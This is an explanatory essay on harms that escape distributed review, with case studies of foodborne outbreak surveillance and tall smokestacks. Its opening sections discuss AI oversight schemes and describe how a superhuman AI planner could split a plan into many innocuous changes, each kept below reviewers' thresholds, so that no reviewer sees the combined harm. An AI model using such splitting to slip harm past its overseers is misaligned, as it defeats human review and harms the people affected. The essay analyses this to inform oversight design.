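# Harms that no single local reviewer can see

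## How review by many local reviewers works and what it can miss

In distributed review, many people or bodies approve a plan, and each answers for one part of it. A plan for a new motorway might go to the parishes along the route, the fire service, the farmers who would lose fields and the treasury official who watches one budget line. Each of these is a local reviewer, someone who judges the plan from one place, period or role, or from one share of its effects. The planner is whoever designs and submits the plan, whether a firm, a government or an AI system. The arrangement is old and usually sensible, because the people who live with a plan notice things that its designer missed. But some damage shows only when the effects are added together, and no local reviewer sees all of them.

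### Why let the affected people review a plan

The classic argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about central economic planning. Hayek granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But a great deal of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and only the people in those circumstances have it. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living from the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers. This kind of knowledge is lost when officials compile statistics for a central planner, because they have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that a central planner must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

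Hayek's argument applies even to a brilliant planner. One who has never learned that the ford floods in March will still send the lorries across it. The argument therefore also applies to AI planners, at least until they have enough sensors and records to collect the local facts themselves. Strictly, though, it supports letting local people decide. Review gives them less power, because the planner still makes the plan and they can only object.

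Hayek also wrote that the man on the spot "cannot decide solely on the basis of his limited but ...", because he has to fit his decision to everyone else's. In a market, prices carry the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its users see a higher price and use less, without needing to know why. Nobody sees the whole market, but what people see overlaps enough for the information to spread. This works badly when an effect has no price or substitute for one. A farmer who pumps from a shared aquifer pays for the electricity but not for the falling water in his neighbours' wells, so even with good local knowledge, he gets no signal about the aquifer.

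Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed the open agency model in 2023 as a way to organise powerful AI systems that allows for review. It is an alternative to the usual picture of a single AI agent that plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. In an open agency, generative models (systems of the kind that produce text or images on request) draft many different plans. Critics evaluate the drafts, and people choose one or ask for revisions. Agents with fixed budgets and deadlines then carry out bounded tasks. Most drafts are discarded. The planner has to write each plan out so that others can act on it, and a badly explained plan is likely to be rejected. Drexler had large, slow projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He also stressed that dividing the roles does not limit how capable the system in any one role may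 be, so the planner could be far more capable than the people who choose.

Drexler did not require the critics to be people the plan affects. Hayek's argument is one reason to include them, and a calculation one reader raised against the proposal is another. Picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what people want, since 2³² is about four billion, while a serious plan takes kilobytes to describe. Nearly everything in the chosen plan therefore comes from the planner. Ten thousand local reviewers who each answer yes or no on their own part supply up to ten thousand bits, about details that a central committee would never have reached.

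*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, proposes a related, more formal model that gives reviewers a view of the whole. Stakeholders would receive reports on both the planned policy and where the world is heading without it, then decide whether to go ahead by something like a weighted majority vote. Before the vote, a "bargaining solver" would calculate what each possible policy is worth to each stakeholder. This calculation could include a small loss to each of a million people, but only if the underlying model of the world included that loss. It is an unproven hypothesis, as davidad acknowledges, that anyone can build a model both accurate enough for this purpose and intelligible to people. Since then, davidad has replaced most of this draft with a later programme, Safeguarded AI.

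### Early statements of the worry

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, gave the problem its best-known name, the "tyranny of small decisions", in 1966. His example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it, the train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather. People went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

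No traveller had made a mistake. One more trip by car made no noticeable difference to the railway's survival, so travellers had little reason to consider it each time. The company had one large decision to make, whether to keep or close the service, and it based that decision on ticket sales. Kahn argued that a hundred people who each make the small choice x are not thereby choosing the large outcome X, and that they might have rejected X if asked.

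Kahn suggested a test in which each resident works out how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train. If that is more than they actually spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure. The test should also check whether the pledges would have covered the cost of running the trains, since they could exceed the old fares and still fall short. Kahn's evidence on the pledges was weak because he relied on his own feelings, but his reasoning does not depend on the Ithaca case. Ticket sales measured only what people would pay for a journey, so they left out what people would pay to know that the train would be there in next winter's snow.

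In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist William Odum (1982) applied the idea to environmental damage ranging from the loss of prime farmland to the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. People dried out the Everglades through separate decisions to add a well, a drainage canal, a road or a retirement village, though nobody chose the overall result. Odum wanted higher levels of government to consider the combined effects, but he recognized that officials find it easier and politically safer to rule on one tract of land than to set a policy for all of them.

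The same worry appears in *The Friendly AI Game*, a thread on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. Participants proposed goals for a superhuman AI, and others explained how each proposal would end in disaster. One participant, Alexandros, offered the rule "Don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of". The AI would contain a working copy of its designer's mind and submit every plan to it. An anonymous commenter objected that the AI might wish to make "ten thousand tiny changes to the world, individually innocuous", some combination of which would be catastrophic. To put such a plan before a human, the commenter argued, the AI would have to summarize the predicted consequences, and an AI that understood which details matter morally would not need the oversight. Another comment in the thread is dated 18 March 2011, so the discussion was under way by then.

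A commenter, ArisKatsaris, replied that a planner can know that somebody will care about something without knowing how much. A mechanic knows that a customer minds paying $200, but not whether he would rather have the money or a working car. A waitress who doesn't know whether a customer is allergic to peanuts mentions that the ice cream contains them and lets him say. On this view, an AI with an imperfect grasp of human concerns could still usefully ask. Alexandros, whose proposal was being criticized, wrote that he had no valid response to the objection for now.

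ArisKatsaris was right that oversight can help a planner who half understands what matters. A waitress can mention peanuts because they are one ingredient, but when the danger lies in how thousands of changes fit together, there may be no single item to mention. Distributed review drops the summary and sends each change to somebody who knows the place where it will happen. This solves the problem of reading the plan, but each of the ten thousand reviewers correctly finds that their own change is harmless, so none of them reports the danger from the combination.

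Another participant, Mass_Driver, asked what counts as a "plan of action". The answer matters because if the planner submits each change as a separate plan, even a single reviewer who reads every page never sees the changes together. Splitting means dividing a project or a harm into parts that each escape scrutiny. It can happen without bad intent, but a superhuman planner (an AI system that plans much better than any of its reviewers) might do it deliberately.

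### Sums, thresholds and the ways harm can lie

*Sum-threshold attacks* (TsviBT, 2023) describes the structure these stories share. Alice sends Bob a list of a hundred numbers through a messenger, and Bob knows that she adds a little random noise to each. The messenger wants the sum to be large. If he adds 100 to the first number, Bob will notice. If he adds 1 to every number, the sum still rises by 100, but Bob attributes each small deviation to noise. The messenger succeeds because his goal depends only on the sum, and Bob notices tampering only if a single number changes by more than some threshold.

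The same arithmetic applies to review. Suppose that *n* reviewers each face a harm *h*ᵢ and object only if it reaches a level *t*. The total harm is *H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ. If every share is just under *t*, nobody objects, and *H* comes close to *n* × *t*. A hundred reviewers can let through almost a hundred times what any of them would tolerate alone. Dividing the review more finely brings in more local knowledge, but it also raises the amount of harm that can pass unless *t* falls as *n* rises. *t* can only fall so far, because reviewers with a very low threshold would constantly object to ordinary fluctuations.

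A reader of the essay pointed out that if Bob suspects what the messenger wants, he can easily catch him by adding up the deviations. TsviBT answered that victims often cannot do this, because the test takes too many resources or because they do not know what to look for. Simon Holm, who works in auditing, noted in the same discussion that auditors must judge whether the misstatements in a company's accounts matter in aggregate, even where none matters alone. This is fairly easy for auditors because every error is in the same unit and one auditor is in charge of the books. Pooling observations from many reviewers, so that somebody can add or compare them, is seldom as easy.

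Harm can be spread over many places, as when a hundred farms each lower the same water table a little. It can also be spread over time. TsviBT imagines a lawsuit in which a frog sues its owner for turning up the stove under its pan a little each day. The defence lawyer demands one occasion on which the owner certainly caused the warming, and the frog cannot name one. An inspector who compares each year only with the year before has much the same problem. Harm can also be spread over many people, as when someone takes a cent from each of a million bank accounts, which is one form of what commenters on TsviBT's essay called salami slicing.

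The remaining possibility is that harm comes from how the parts interact. TsviBT quotes the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who observes that someone who studies a birdcage one wire at a time, however closely, will never understand why the bird does not fly around the wire.

The cents and the cage are examples of two different kinds of harm. Aggregate harm is large in total, although each share of it is small. Each customer loses one cent, and the million losses add up to the full ten thousand dollars. Emergent harm exists only in the whole, not in any one part. Suppose every farmer in a region switches to the same high-yielding potato. Each field does better than before, but a single blight can now destroy the entire crop. If an official asked the farmers how much damage the switch had done to their own fields, the answers would add up to zero. To find the harm, the official would have to ask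 what each farmer had planted and notice that the answers were all the same.

Tipping points are also a kind of emergent harm, though at first the contributions only add up. As one outfall after another adds nutrients to a lake, the water may stay clear for years until one more load, no bigger than the others, fills it with algae.

### Three ways for local review to fail

The remedy depends on why the reviewer fails to stop the harm, which is a separate question from how the harm is distributed. For example, a village might draw its water from a river with factories upstream.

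The villagers may notice nothing, because the chemical has no taste and the few illnesses it causes look like any other illness. However careful they are, they need an instrument that detects the chemical, or records from other villages to compare with their own.

A villager may have a laboratory reading that is below the level at which the authority opens a file. This level is a review threshold, the size below which nobody has to report, examine or contest an effect. The authority discards such readings, often for a decent reason, because it would get nothing else done if it investigated every trace. A lower threshold would help here, or a rule that requires someone to add up the readings that fall below it.

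In some cases, everyone in a village knows that the pollution reading is high, but the factory is across a border and only residents of the other district may speak at the permit hearing. More monitoring would only further document the harm, because the village lacks a right to object or a body obliged to hear its objection.

Real cases can mix these failures. The Ithaca travellers knew they valued the train, but the effect of any one trip was too small to be worth thinking about, which resembles the reading below the threshold. Nobody ever asked them the larger question either, which resembles the closed hearing. Kahn's prepaid tickets would have dealt with both problems, because a pledge for the whole year is large enough to think about and the railway could have counted the pledges before it decided.

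## Outbreaks of food poisoning with only a few cases in each place

Food poisoning is a real example of the problem faced by the villagers who drink from a polluted river and notice nothing. A local health department is in much the same position as a local reviewer, though it isn't asked to approve anything. It sees the patients in its own area and has to judge from them whether food eaten across the country is contaminated. American laboratories have pooled their findings from such patients since 1996, providing a thirty-year record of what pooling can do.

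### From the church supper to the national brand

In *Emerging foodborne diseases*, Tauxe (1997) contrasted the traditional outbreak with a kind that investigators were finding more and more often. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The traditional outbreak follows a church supper, picnic or wedding. Somebody makes a mistake in a small kitchen shortly before the meal, and a large share of the guests fall ill at about the same time. They know one another and soon realize what has happened. The local health department finds and corrects the mistake without outside help.

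The newer kind of outbreak starts in a field, packing shed or factory that supplies the whole country. A lightly contaminated product goes out to shops everywhere and makes a few people ill in each of many places. In 1995, salmonella in orange juice caused 63 known cases across 21 states, an average of three per state. The patients have mostly never met, and the food may be gone before anyone asks about it. In most places the extra cases are too few to stand out from the usual stomach illness. Tauxe wrote that officials detect these outbreaks only when the cases happen to cluster in one place, when the germ is unusual, or when laboratories compare strains collected over a wide area.

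The cases can also be spread thinly over years. Reports of *Salmonella* Enteritidis, one of more than 2,000 types of salmonella, began to climb sharply in New England in 1978, one isolated patient at a time. Investigators traced a nursing home outbreak to eggs in 1982. They did not fully appreciate the role of eggs until 1986, when stuffed pasta made with raw egg sickened an estimated 3,000 people in seven states. By then the type was on its way to becoming the most common in the country. Tauxe thought that investigating the first scattered cases might have prevented this.

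Dispersed outbreaks cause a disproportionate share of illnesses and deaths. According to *Surveillance for Foodborne Disease Outbreaks*, which covers the United States from 2009 to 2015, outbreaks that crossed state lines made up only 3% of the total but caused 11% of the illnesses and 54% of the deaths. The deadliest, caused by listeria on cantaloupes, spanned 28 states and killed 33 people. These figures include only detected outbreaks.

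### The ice cream outbreak of 1994

Schwan's made ice cream at a plant in Marshall, Minnesota, and sold it throughout the country, mostly by home delivery. Some of the tanker trucks that brought pasteurized ice cream mix to the plant had carried raw liquid egg on the previous trip, and the mix was not pasteurized again. In *A national outbreak of Salmonella enteritidis infections from ice cream*, Hennessy, Hedberg and colleagues concluded that the mix had most likely picked up salmonella in these trucks.

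The Minnesota health department was the first to notice the outbreak. CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella enteritidis Associated with Nationally Distributed Ice Cream Products* reports that the department received 80 confirmed cases of *Salmonella* Enteritidis between 19 September and 10 October 1994, compared with 96 in all of 1993. On 5 and 6 October its staff questioned 15 patients and 15 neighbours of similar age who were not ill. Eleven of the patients had eaten Schwan's ice cream, compared with two of the neighbours. The study was too small to show how strong the link was (the odds ratio was 10, but the data were consistent with anything from 1.4 to 434), but the evidence was enough for the company to stop production and distribution on 7 October. Over four days that week, 2,014 people rang the department to report that they had eaten the suspect products and had diarrhoea.

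Hennessy and his co-workers surveyed the company's customers and estimated that 224,000 people had fallen ill, or 6.6% of those who ate the ice cream. Axios' *How Cyclospora cases compare to the biggest U.S. foodborne outbreaks* (2026) still lists the outbreak among the largest in American history. But 224,000 is fewer than the number of foodborne illnesses that occur every two days, based on CDC's current estimate of 48 million a year.

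Health departments saw almost none of the illnesses. Outbreak Database's *1994 Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Enteritidis Infections Linked to Schwan's Ice Cream* gives 593 confirmed cases, about one for every 380 people thought to have been ill. Forty-one states reported confirmed or probable cases, an average of roughly 14 confirmed cases per state. Minnesota had far more than the average, so most of the others must have had fewer. Cases go missing at every stage before they reach an official. The sick person has to see a doctor and give a sample, and then a laboratory has to test for the right germ and report the result.

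*Salmonella* Enteritidis already accounted for 21% of the salmonella that laboratories reported in 1993, so a dozen extra cases didn't stand out in most states, though they might have caused alarm if the germ had been rare. Tauxe attributed the discovery to vigorous routine surveillance in Minnesota and a surge in cases in one area in the south of the state. Without that cluster close to the plant, the ice cream might have stayed on sale for much longer.

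### How weak signals add up

Counts of illness vary by chance. A district that expects 100 cases of salmonella in a season will seldom get exactly 100. The standard deviation is the usual size of this variation. When cases occur independently, it is about the square root of the expected number, so here it is about 10. The count will fall between 90 and 110 in roughly two seasons out of three. The standard score is the number of standard deviations by which a count exceeds the expected number.

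Minnesota's score in 1994 was about 30. At the previous year's rate, the state would have had about six cases in those three weeks, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, but it had 80. Salmonella is more common in the warm months, though even a generous allowance for that would leave the score far higher than chance would explain.

Suppose 400 districts each expect 100 cases, and contaminated food adds 3 more in each. Every district has a score of 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. Chance alone produces a score at least that high more than a third of the time, so no health department has any reason to investigate.

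Across all the districts together, the expected total is 40,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 200, the square root of 40,000. The contamination has added 1,200 cases, which gives a score of 6. Chance would produce a score that high about once in a billion seasons. Combining the districts multiplies the extra cases by 400 but the chance variation by only 20, because high counts in some districts cancel low counts in others. In general, if *n* districts each expect *b* cases and get *s* extra, the local score is *s*/√*b* and the pooled score is √*n* times as large.

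Detection improves further if a laboratory can tell strains apart. Suppose the contaminated food carries a single strain that normally makes up 1% of cases. The expected national count for that strain is then 400 cases, with a standard deviation of 20, so the same 1,200 extra cases give a score of 60.

| What is counted | Expected cases | Standard deviation | Extra cases | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
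| All strains, one district | 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All strains, 400 districts | 40,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 6 |
| One strain, one district | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One strain, 400 districts | 400 | 20 | 1,200 | 60 |

A district with a good laboratory would still struggle to manage alone, although the third row might suggest otherwise. When a district expects one case of a strain, it will get four or more by chance about 2% of the time. If a hundred such strains are in circulation, each district will have about two false alarms every season. The 400 districts will have more than 700 false alarms between them, with the real outbreak mixed in among them.

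Pooling counts without identifying strains can cause false alarms. The calculation assumes that chance affects each district separately, but a hot summer or a change in testing affects them all. If a hot summer raises salmonella by 3% everywhere, it also adds 1,200 cases and produces a score of 6, even if no product is contaminated. It would add only about 12 cases of any one strain, however, which is well within chance variation. Identifying the strain therefore helps investigators distinguish a contaminated product from a seasonal rise. We could use the same calculation to estimate how much harm a planner could hide from reviewers who pool their counts and from reviewers who don't.

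### From a patient's sample to a recall

PulseNet is the laboratory network that lets American health officials sort cases by strain and count them across the country. State laboratories had been sorting salmonella into broad types since 1962, and Tauxe remarked that the result usually did little to help the individual patient. It was useful for linking that patient to others. PulseNet's founders wanted to sort cases much more finely.

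The process begins when somebody is ill enough to see a doctor. A clinical laboratory grows bacteria from the patient's stool sample and sends the culture, known as an isolate, to a public health laboratory. For the network's first two decades, technicians there took a DNA fingerprint of the bacteria using pulsed-field gel electrophoresis. They cut the DNA with an enzyme, then used an electric field to pull the pieces through a gel. Shorter pieces travel further, so the pieces form a pattern of bands, like a barcode. Bacteria from the same contaminated food usually have the same pattern.

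The laboratory uploads the pattern to a national database, along with details such as the patient's age, sex and state. *Investigations of Possible Multistate Outbreaks of Salmonella, Shiga Toxin–Producing Escherichia coli* (Marshall, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at CDC then looks for patterns that are becoming more frequent. If people in two or more states have the same strain, their cases form a cluster, or possible outbreak, and CDC's epidemiologists decide whether to pursue it. Among other things, they check a cumulative sum, a running total of how far the counts have exceeded expectations. A small excess that recurs week after week will eventually show up in it.

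At this stage investigators may not know which food is responsible. State and local officials interview the patients, often with a long standard questionnaire about what they ate. Investigators compare the answers with a survey of healthy people, because even if most patients ate chicken, that means little if most other people did too. Once they suspect a food, they trace purchase and shipping records to see whether it came from one farm or factory. They may inspect that site and take samples. If the evidence supports the link, the company usually recalls the product, and regulators can sometimes force it to.

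Many alarms do not lead to a confirmed outbreak. CDC and its partners detected 230 possible multistate outbreaks in 2016 and investigated 174. They set aside 56 of those 174 for reasons such as all the cases being in one state or a laboratory's own materials being contaminated. Of the remaining 118, they judged 50 to be real outbreaks and traced 39 to a kind of food or animal. Half of the investigations took longer than 37 days. Officials can tell from a high standard score that something is probably going on, but they need weeks of telephone calls to find out what it is.

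### What the network costs and what it prevents

Ribot, Freeman and colleagues, who all worked at CDC, report in *PulseNet* (2019) that PulseNet's laboratories fingerprint over 75,000 isolates a year and that the network costs about $10–15 million a year to run. They cite an estimate that it prevents 270,000 illnesses a year and saves more than $500 million in medical costs and lost work. Those savings would be at least thirty times the running cost.

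The estimate comes from a 2016 economic evaluation by Scharff and colleagues. Brown, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program*, report that that evaluation used information from two representative outbreaks and from recalls. Nobody can count illnesses that did not happen, so any such estimate depends heavily on its model. It is also hard to check against official statistics because, as Brown's group point out, better tracing may reduce the number of people who fall ill while raising the share of illnesses that officials observe, so the recorded total could rise or fall.

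They also describe two ways tracing can prevent illness. Investigators can end an outbreak sooner, and a company has more reason to invest in safety if investigators are likely to trace an outbreak to it. The second effect could protect people who never eat a recalled product.

In 2019 PulseNet finished replacing the gel patterns with whole-genome sequencing, which reads almost all of a bacterium's DNA. Sequencing can distinguish strains that look identical on a gel, which is a particular problem with common strains such as the salmonella in the ice cream. In the arithmetic above, this reduces the background, so the extra cases stand out more. Brown's group, at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), estimated the effect of a shared public database of these sequences. Each additional 1,000 sequences was associated with about six fewer recorded illnesses a year from each of three germs.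 After allowing for the many illnesses that nobody records, the group estimated the benefit at nearly $500 million a year by 2019, against a cost of about $22 million. The FDA was evaluating a sequencing network it had created, and the analysis relied on yearly national figures, which make it hard to separate the effect of sequencing from other changes.

Australia offered a better comparison because its states adopted sequencing at different times, from Victoria in January 2016 to Tasmania in August 2023. Nghiem, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of integrated genomic surveillance on non-typhoidal Salmonella infection in Australia*, used weekly case reports from 2009 to early 2024. They used data from the states and weeks that did not yet have sequencing to estimate how many cases there would have been without it, then compared this with the number reported after sequencing began.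 Sequencing was associated with 11.6% to 17.5% fewer salmonella cases, depending on the model, or about 7,200 to 10,900 fewer a year. A simpler model gave 7.9%. All of these exceed the 4.2% reduction needed for sequencing to pay for itself, according to an earlier estimate.

The fall was clear only in the twenty most common types of salmonella, which accounted for 72% of infections. This is consistent with a real effect, since laboratories gave priority to sequencing those types. During the same years, however, Australia was also trying out a vaccine for laying hens against one of them, *Salmonella* Typhimurium. The method allows for anything that affected every state in the same week, but a measure that reached some states before others could still look like an effect of sequencing. The study measures the gain from identifying bacteria more precisely. It provides little evidence about the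 value of pooling itself, because Australia already had a national reporting system and older ways of typing bacteria.

### What makes the reports add up

Local reports can be added together only if reviewers record the same thing in the same way. Ribot and his co-workers regard this as one of the keys to PulseNet's success. Every laboratory follows the same methods, so a technician in Oregon can compare a result directly with one from Georgia. PulseNet first tried sequencing during the 2010 cholera outbreak in Haiti but took eight more years to introduce it for all the major foodborne germs, partly because laboratories at home and abroad had to agree on how to analyse the data. Pooling users' reports about AI systems would require a similar agreement about what to record.

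PulseNet's records are comparable because they leave out the kind of local detail that Hayek wanted to keep, including almost everything a patient's doctor knows. The database can show that forty strangers have the same strain, but not what they ate. Interviewers get that information by asking patients which restaurant they went to and whether the taco had lettuce in it.

Someone must also look at the combined data from all the states. When the ice cream outbreak began, state laboratories had been sorting salmonella by type for three decades and shared their data with CDC, yet the alarm came from Minnesota. By 1997, CDC routinely used a program that flagged possible outbreaks in the national salmonella data as soon as the reports came in.

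Doctors increasingly use rapid tests that identify a germ without growing it. Patients can start treatment sooner, but the tests leave no isolate to fingerprint, which threatens the supply of records. Public health laboratories can grow the bacteria from the leftover sample, but this greatly increases their workload. Ribot's group warned that if fewer isolates arrive, the network will become much worse at detecting dispersed outbreaks. Each doctor who orders the quicker test is making a sensible choice, as was each Ithaca traveller who took the car.

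### PulseNet and FoodNet since 2025

PulseNet has kept running and grown. According to CDC, it moved to a cloud-based platform in 2024, added four more kinds of bacteria in 2025 and included over 60 American public health laboratories in 2026. Its staffing is less secure. In June 2025, Food Safety News (2025) reported that CDC had already lost several laboratory posts and that a budget request would halve the agency's funding. In late November 2026, Kowalcyk (2026) was still discussing the effects of federal cuts to food safety funding and staff in *How Funding Reductions, Limited Personnel, and Relocations are Impacting Food Surveillance*.

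The clearest cutback was to FoodNet, a separate programme in which health officials in ten states regularly contact clinical laboratories to make sure they hear of every infection. CIDRAP's *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* reported that from July 2025 the states had to track only two germs, salmonella and a dangerous group of *E. coli*, instead of eight. CDC's *About FoodNet* points out that other systems still monitor the remaining six, that FoodNet was never meant to detect outbreaks and that PulseNet's work has not changed. FoodNet measures how common each infection is and whether it is rising. That still matters for finding outbreaks, because a standard score is reliable only if the expected number used to calculate it is accurate.

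A year later the country had a large outbreak of *Cyclospora*, one of the germs that FoodNet no longer required states to track. It is a parasite that causes a long bout of diarrhoea, and PulseNet, which tracks bacteria, does not cover it. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) attributes 12,883 confirmed cases in 21 states to iceberg lettuce from a single processor, Taylor Farms de Mexico. The first patient fell ill on 14 June. By 13 July CDC had reports of just over 400 linked cases, from four states. Michigan's health department examined what 190 patients had eaten at Taco Bell and found that 90% remembered eating iceberg lettuce, while the FDA traced the restaurants' lettuce to the processor. The company recalled the lettuce on 17 July. Most of the patients were already ill by then, and new infections had peaked at more than 1,000 in a day.

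This signal was much stronger than the one most states had from the ice cream outbreak in 1994. CDC's *Cyclospora Case Data* shows 20,996 confirmed infections acquired in the United States from May to August, from all sources, compared with 1,180 in the same months of 2025. But CDC receives a case about six weeks after the patient's first symptoms, so the national count in mid-July mostly reflected June. Pooling data can reveal a harm that no single district would notice, but too late for most of the people affected.

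Experts disagreed about how much federal cuts were to blame. *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* (Wells and Armour, 2026) reported warnings from food safety leaders that the cuts had made outbreaks harder to detect and stop. Rodney Rohde, a laboratory scientist at Texas State University, told Semafor that the change to FoodNet alone had probably made little difference to this outbreak. Sarah Sorscher of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, told OPB that the delays were a symptom of a crisis in state and local health departments, whose staff phone patients to ask what they ate (*Record cyclosporiasis outbreak tests the response of a 'weakened' health system*, 2026). Many of the experts in that report said the decline had begun long before the recent cuts.

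## Smokestacks that cleaned local air and polluted distant regions

Salmonella spreads the same way whether or not anyone counts cases, but a company that burns coal knows where officials measure the air and can design its plant accordingly. In the 1970s many American power companies did this by building very tall smokestacks, which helped the air near the plants meet legal limits while the wind carried the pollution to other states.

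### What the monitors measured

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 were the first comprehensive American law on air pollution. Under the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal. *Air Quality* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how officials check these limits. Each limit caps a pollutant's concentration in the air, averaged over time, which ground-level monitors measure in each locality. The states draw up plans to meet the limits and set a maximum emission rate for each large plant, based partly on models of how the plant will affect the air. Each state is therefore a local reviewer of its plants.

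It made sense to measure pollution at ground level, where people breathe, but a plant can lower that reading without emitting any less. If it releases the same smoke higher up, where winds are usually faster, the smoke spreads through much more air before any of it comes down.

The simplest textbook model of a plume gives the highest concentration at ground level as *C* = *kQ*/*h*², where *Q* is the rate of emissions, *h* is the height the plume reaches and *k* depends on the weather. If a company doubles the height and changes nothing else, the peak concentration falls to a quarter. It could then emit four times as much, and the peak would return to its original level.

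Georgia's official plan let plants trade cleaner local air for pollution in distant regions. It made a plant's permitted emissions depend on the height of its stack and set no upper limit on height, according to *Good Engineering Practice and the Tall Stack Rules*, a 1989 law journal article. EPA approved the plan in 1972.

The United States had two stacks above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. At the end of 2010, GAO counted 284 stacks of at least 500 feet operating at 172 coal plants. About a third of the stacks were in five states along the Ohio River Valley. The tallest, at Rockport in Indiana, was 1,038 feet.

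Cutting emissions was expensive. A scrubber treats the exhaust gas with limestone or lime, and the most effective kind removes 80–99% of the sulphur dioxide. GAO cites a 2007 estimate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a full set of pollution controls for a typical 500-megawatt plant cost $107 million if the plant was new and $165 million if it already existed. In GAO's survey, 56% of the boilers attached to tall stacks still had no scrubber, and most of those boilers dated from before 1980.

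### The harm downwind

Coal plants emit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which react in the air as they travel. They form acid rain, which harms plants and life in lakes and streams, and fine particles, which can cause or worsen lung disease. Nitrogen oxides also help form ozone, which causes breathing problems too.

A monitor beside the plant could not detect most of this damage because the harmful substances had not yet formed when the plume passed overhead. The reactions that form them take time, and a tall stack allows more time before the plume reaches the ground. The products can then travel far. On some summer nights, for example, a band of fast wind several hundred feet up carries ozone hundreds of miles, and the ozone mixes down to the ground the next day as the air warms.

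Monitors in the downwind states detected the ozone and particles. But officials there could not tell from the readings which of several hundred smokestacks the pollution came from, and they had no say in the smokestacks' permits. By 2010 EPA had found that emissions from 31 eastern states and the District of Columbia were preventing downwind states from meeting the limits for ozone and particles.

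It is uncertain how much of this harm the tall stacks caused. The experts GAO consulted agreed that tall stacks generally spread pollution further, but they had difficulty separating the effect of height from that of weather, total emissions, and the temperature and speed of the gas. Hot, fast-moving gas from a short stack can rise higher than cooler gas from a tall one. GAO found little research on the question, and EPA's modellers had not used their model of interstate pollution to answer it.

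Tall stacks may have done more damage by letting companies avoid building scrubbers than by carrying sulphur farther. Much of the sulphur would probably have crossed state lines from shorter stacks too. But a plant that could meet the local limits through height alone had less need of a scrubber, so it released gas that a scrubber would have captured. Tall stacks would have added to pollution in this way even if height made little difference to how far the gas travelled.

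### Ignoring the extra height

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the Georgia plan in court. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could accept taller stacks only where limits on emissions were unachievable, infeasible or insufficient. *Good Engineering Practice and the Tall Stack Rules* recounts that the judges cited growing scientific agreement that harm to health depended more on acid sulphates, which form from sulphur dioxide, than on the concentration of sulphur dioxide. They concluded that a system that did not reduce total emissions would not protect the public.

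Congress restricted the use of tall stacks in 1977, when it added Section 123 to the Clean Air Act. A company may still build a stack as high as it likes, but when a state sets the plant's emission limit, it must ignore any height beyond "good engineering practice", which is the height needed to keep smoke out of the turbulent air behind nearby buildings. That turbulence can drag smoke to the ground close to the plant, so companies can still get credit for the height that protects the neighbours.

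For stacks built since January 1979, EPA's formula for this height is *H* + 1.5*L*, where *H* is the height of the nearby building and *L* is the smaller of its height and width. A company may count up to 65 metres (about 213 feet) of any stack's height even if the formula gives less, and it can claim more than the formula allows if a physical model or field study shows that the extra height is necessary.

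Suppose a plant has an 800-foot stack beside a boiler building that is 200 feet high and 300 feet wide. *L* is the smaller of the building's two dimensions, 200 feet, so the height that counts is 200 + 1.5 × 200 = 500 feet. The state has to set the plant's limit as if the stack ended there. In the textbook model, if we ignore how far the hot gas rises above the stack, the plant may emit (500/800)², or 39%, of what the full height would have allowed. The company can keep the other 300 feet, but they no longer help it meet its limit.

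EPA took five years to produce detailed rules, and the legal dispute continued until 1988, when a court largely upheld a version from 1985. GAO obtained the good engineering practice height for 48 tall stacks built since then and found that 17 exceeded it. One at the Hammond plant in Georgia was 675 feet high, but only 464 feet counted under the rules. Companies built 15 of the 17 as replacements while installing pollution controls, and every boiler attached to the 17 had a scrubber. Utilities gave reasons for the extra height, such as clearing the walls of a valley. Section 123 seems to have removed the old incentive to build tall stacks instead of cutting emissions, although stricter rules on emissions had also made scrubbers harder to avoid.

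But under section 123, regulators still judge each plant by its effect on nearby air. A hundred plants with stacks of the approved height could all pass and together acidify lakes in the next state.

### Giving downwind states a say

The Clean Air Act's good neighbor provision requires each state to prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet the national limits, or that interfere with its efforts to keep meeting them. Congress passed an early version in 1977, along with a section that lets a downwind state ask EPA to restrict particular plants in other states. Reviewers now have to consider air hundreds of miles from the smokestack.

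But the word "significantly" creates a new review threshold, because someone has to decide which contributions are too small to matter. EPA also needs computer models to estimate whose pollution ended up where. It has usually dealt with many states together, including 22 in 1998 and 28 in 2005. In 2008, a court found serious flaws in the 2005 rule but left it in place while EPA wrote a replacement.

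The latest rule, EPA's Good Neighbor Plan, is on hold. In 2023 EPA fully or partly rejected the plans that 21 states had submitted for the 2015 ozone limit. It then issued the Good Neighbor Plan, which restricted nitrogen oxides from power plants and factories in 23 states. EPA estimated at the time that this would save 1,000 lives a year, according to *EPA Unveils Proposal to Revoke Parts of Good Neighbor Plan*, a statement from the Environmental Defense Fund, which supports the plan.

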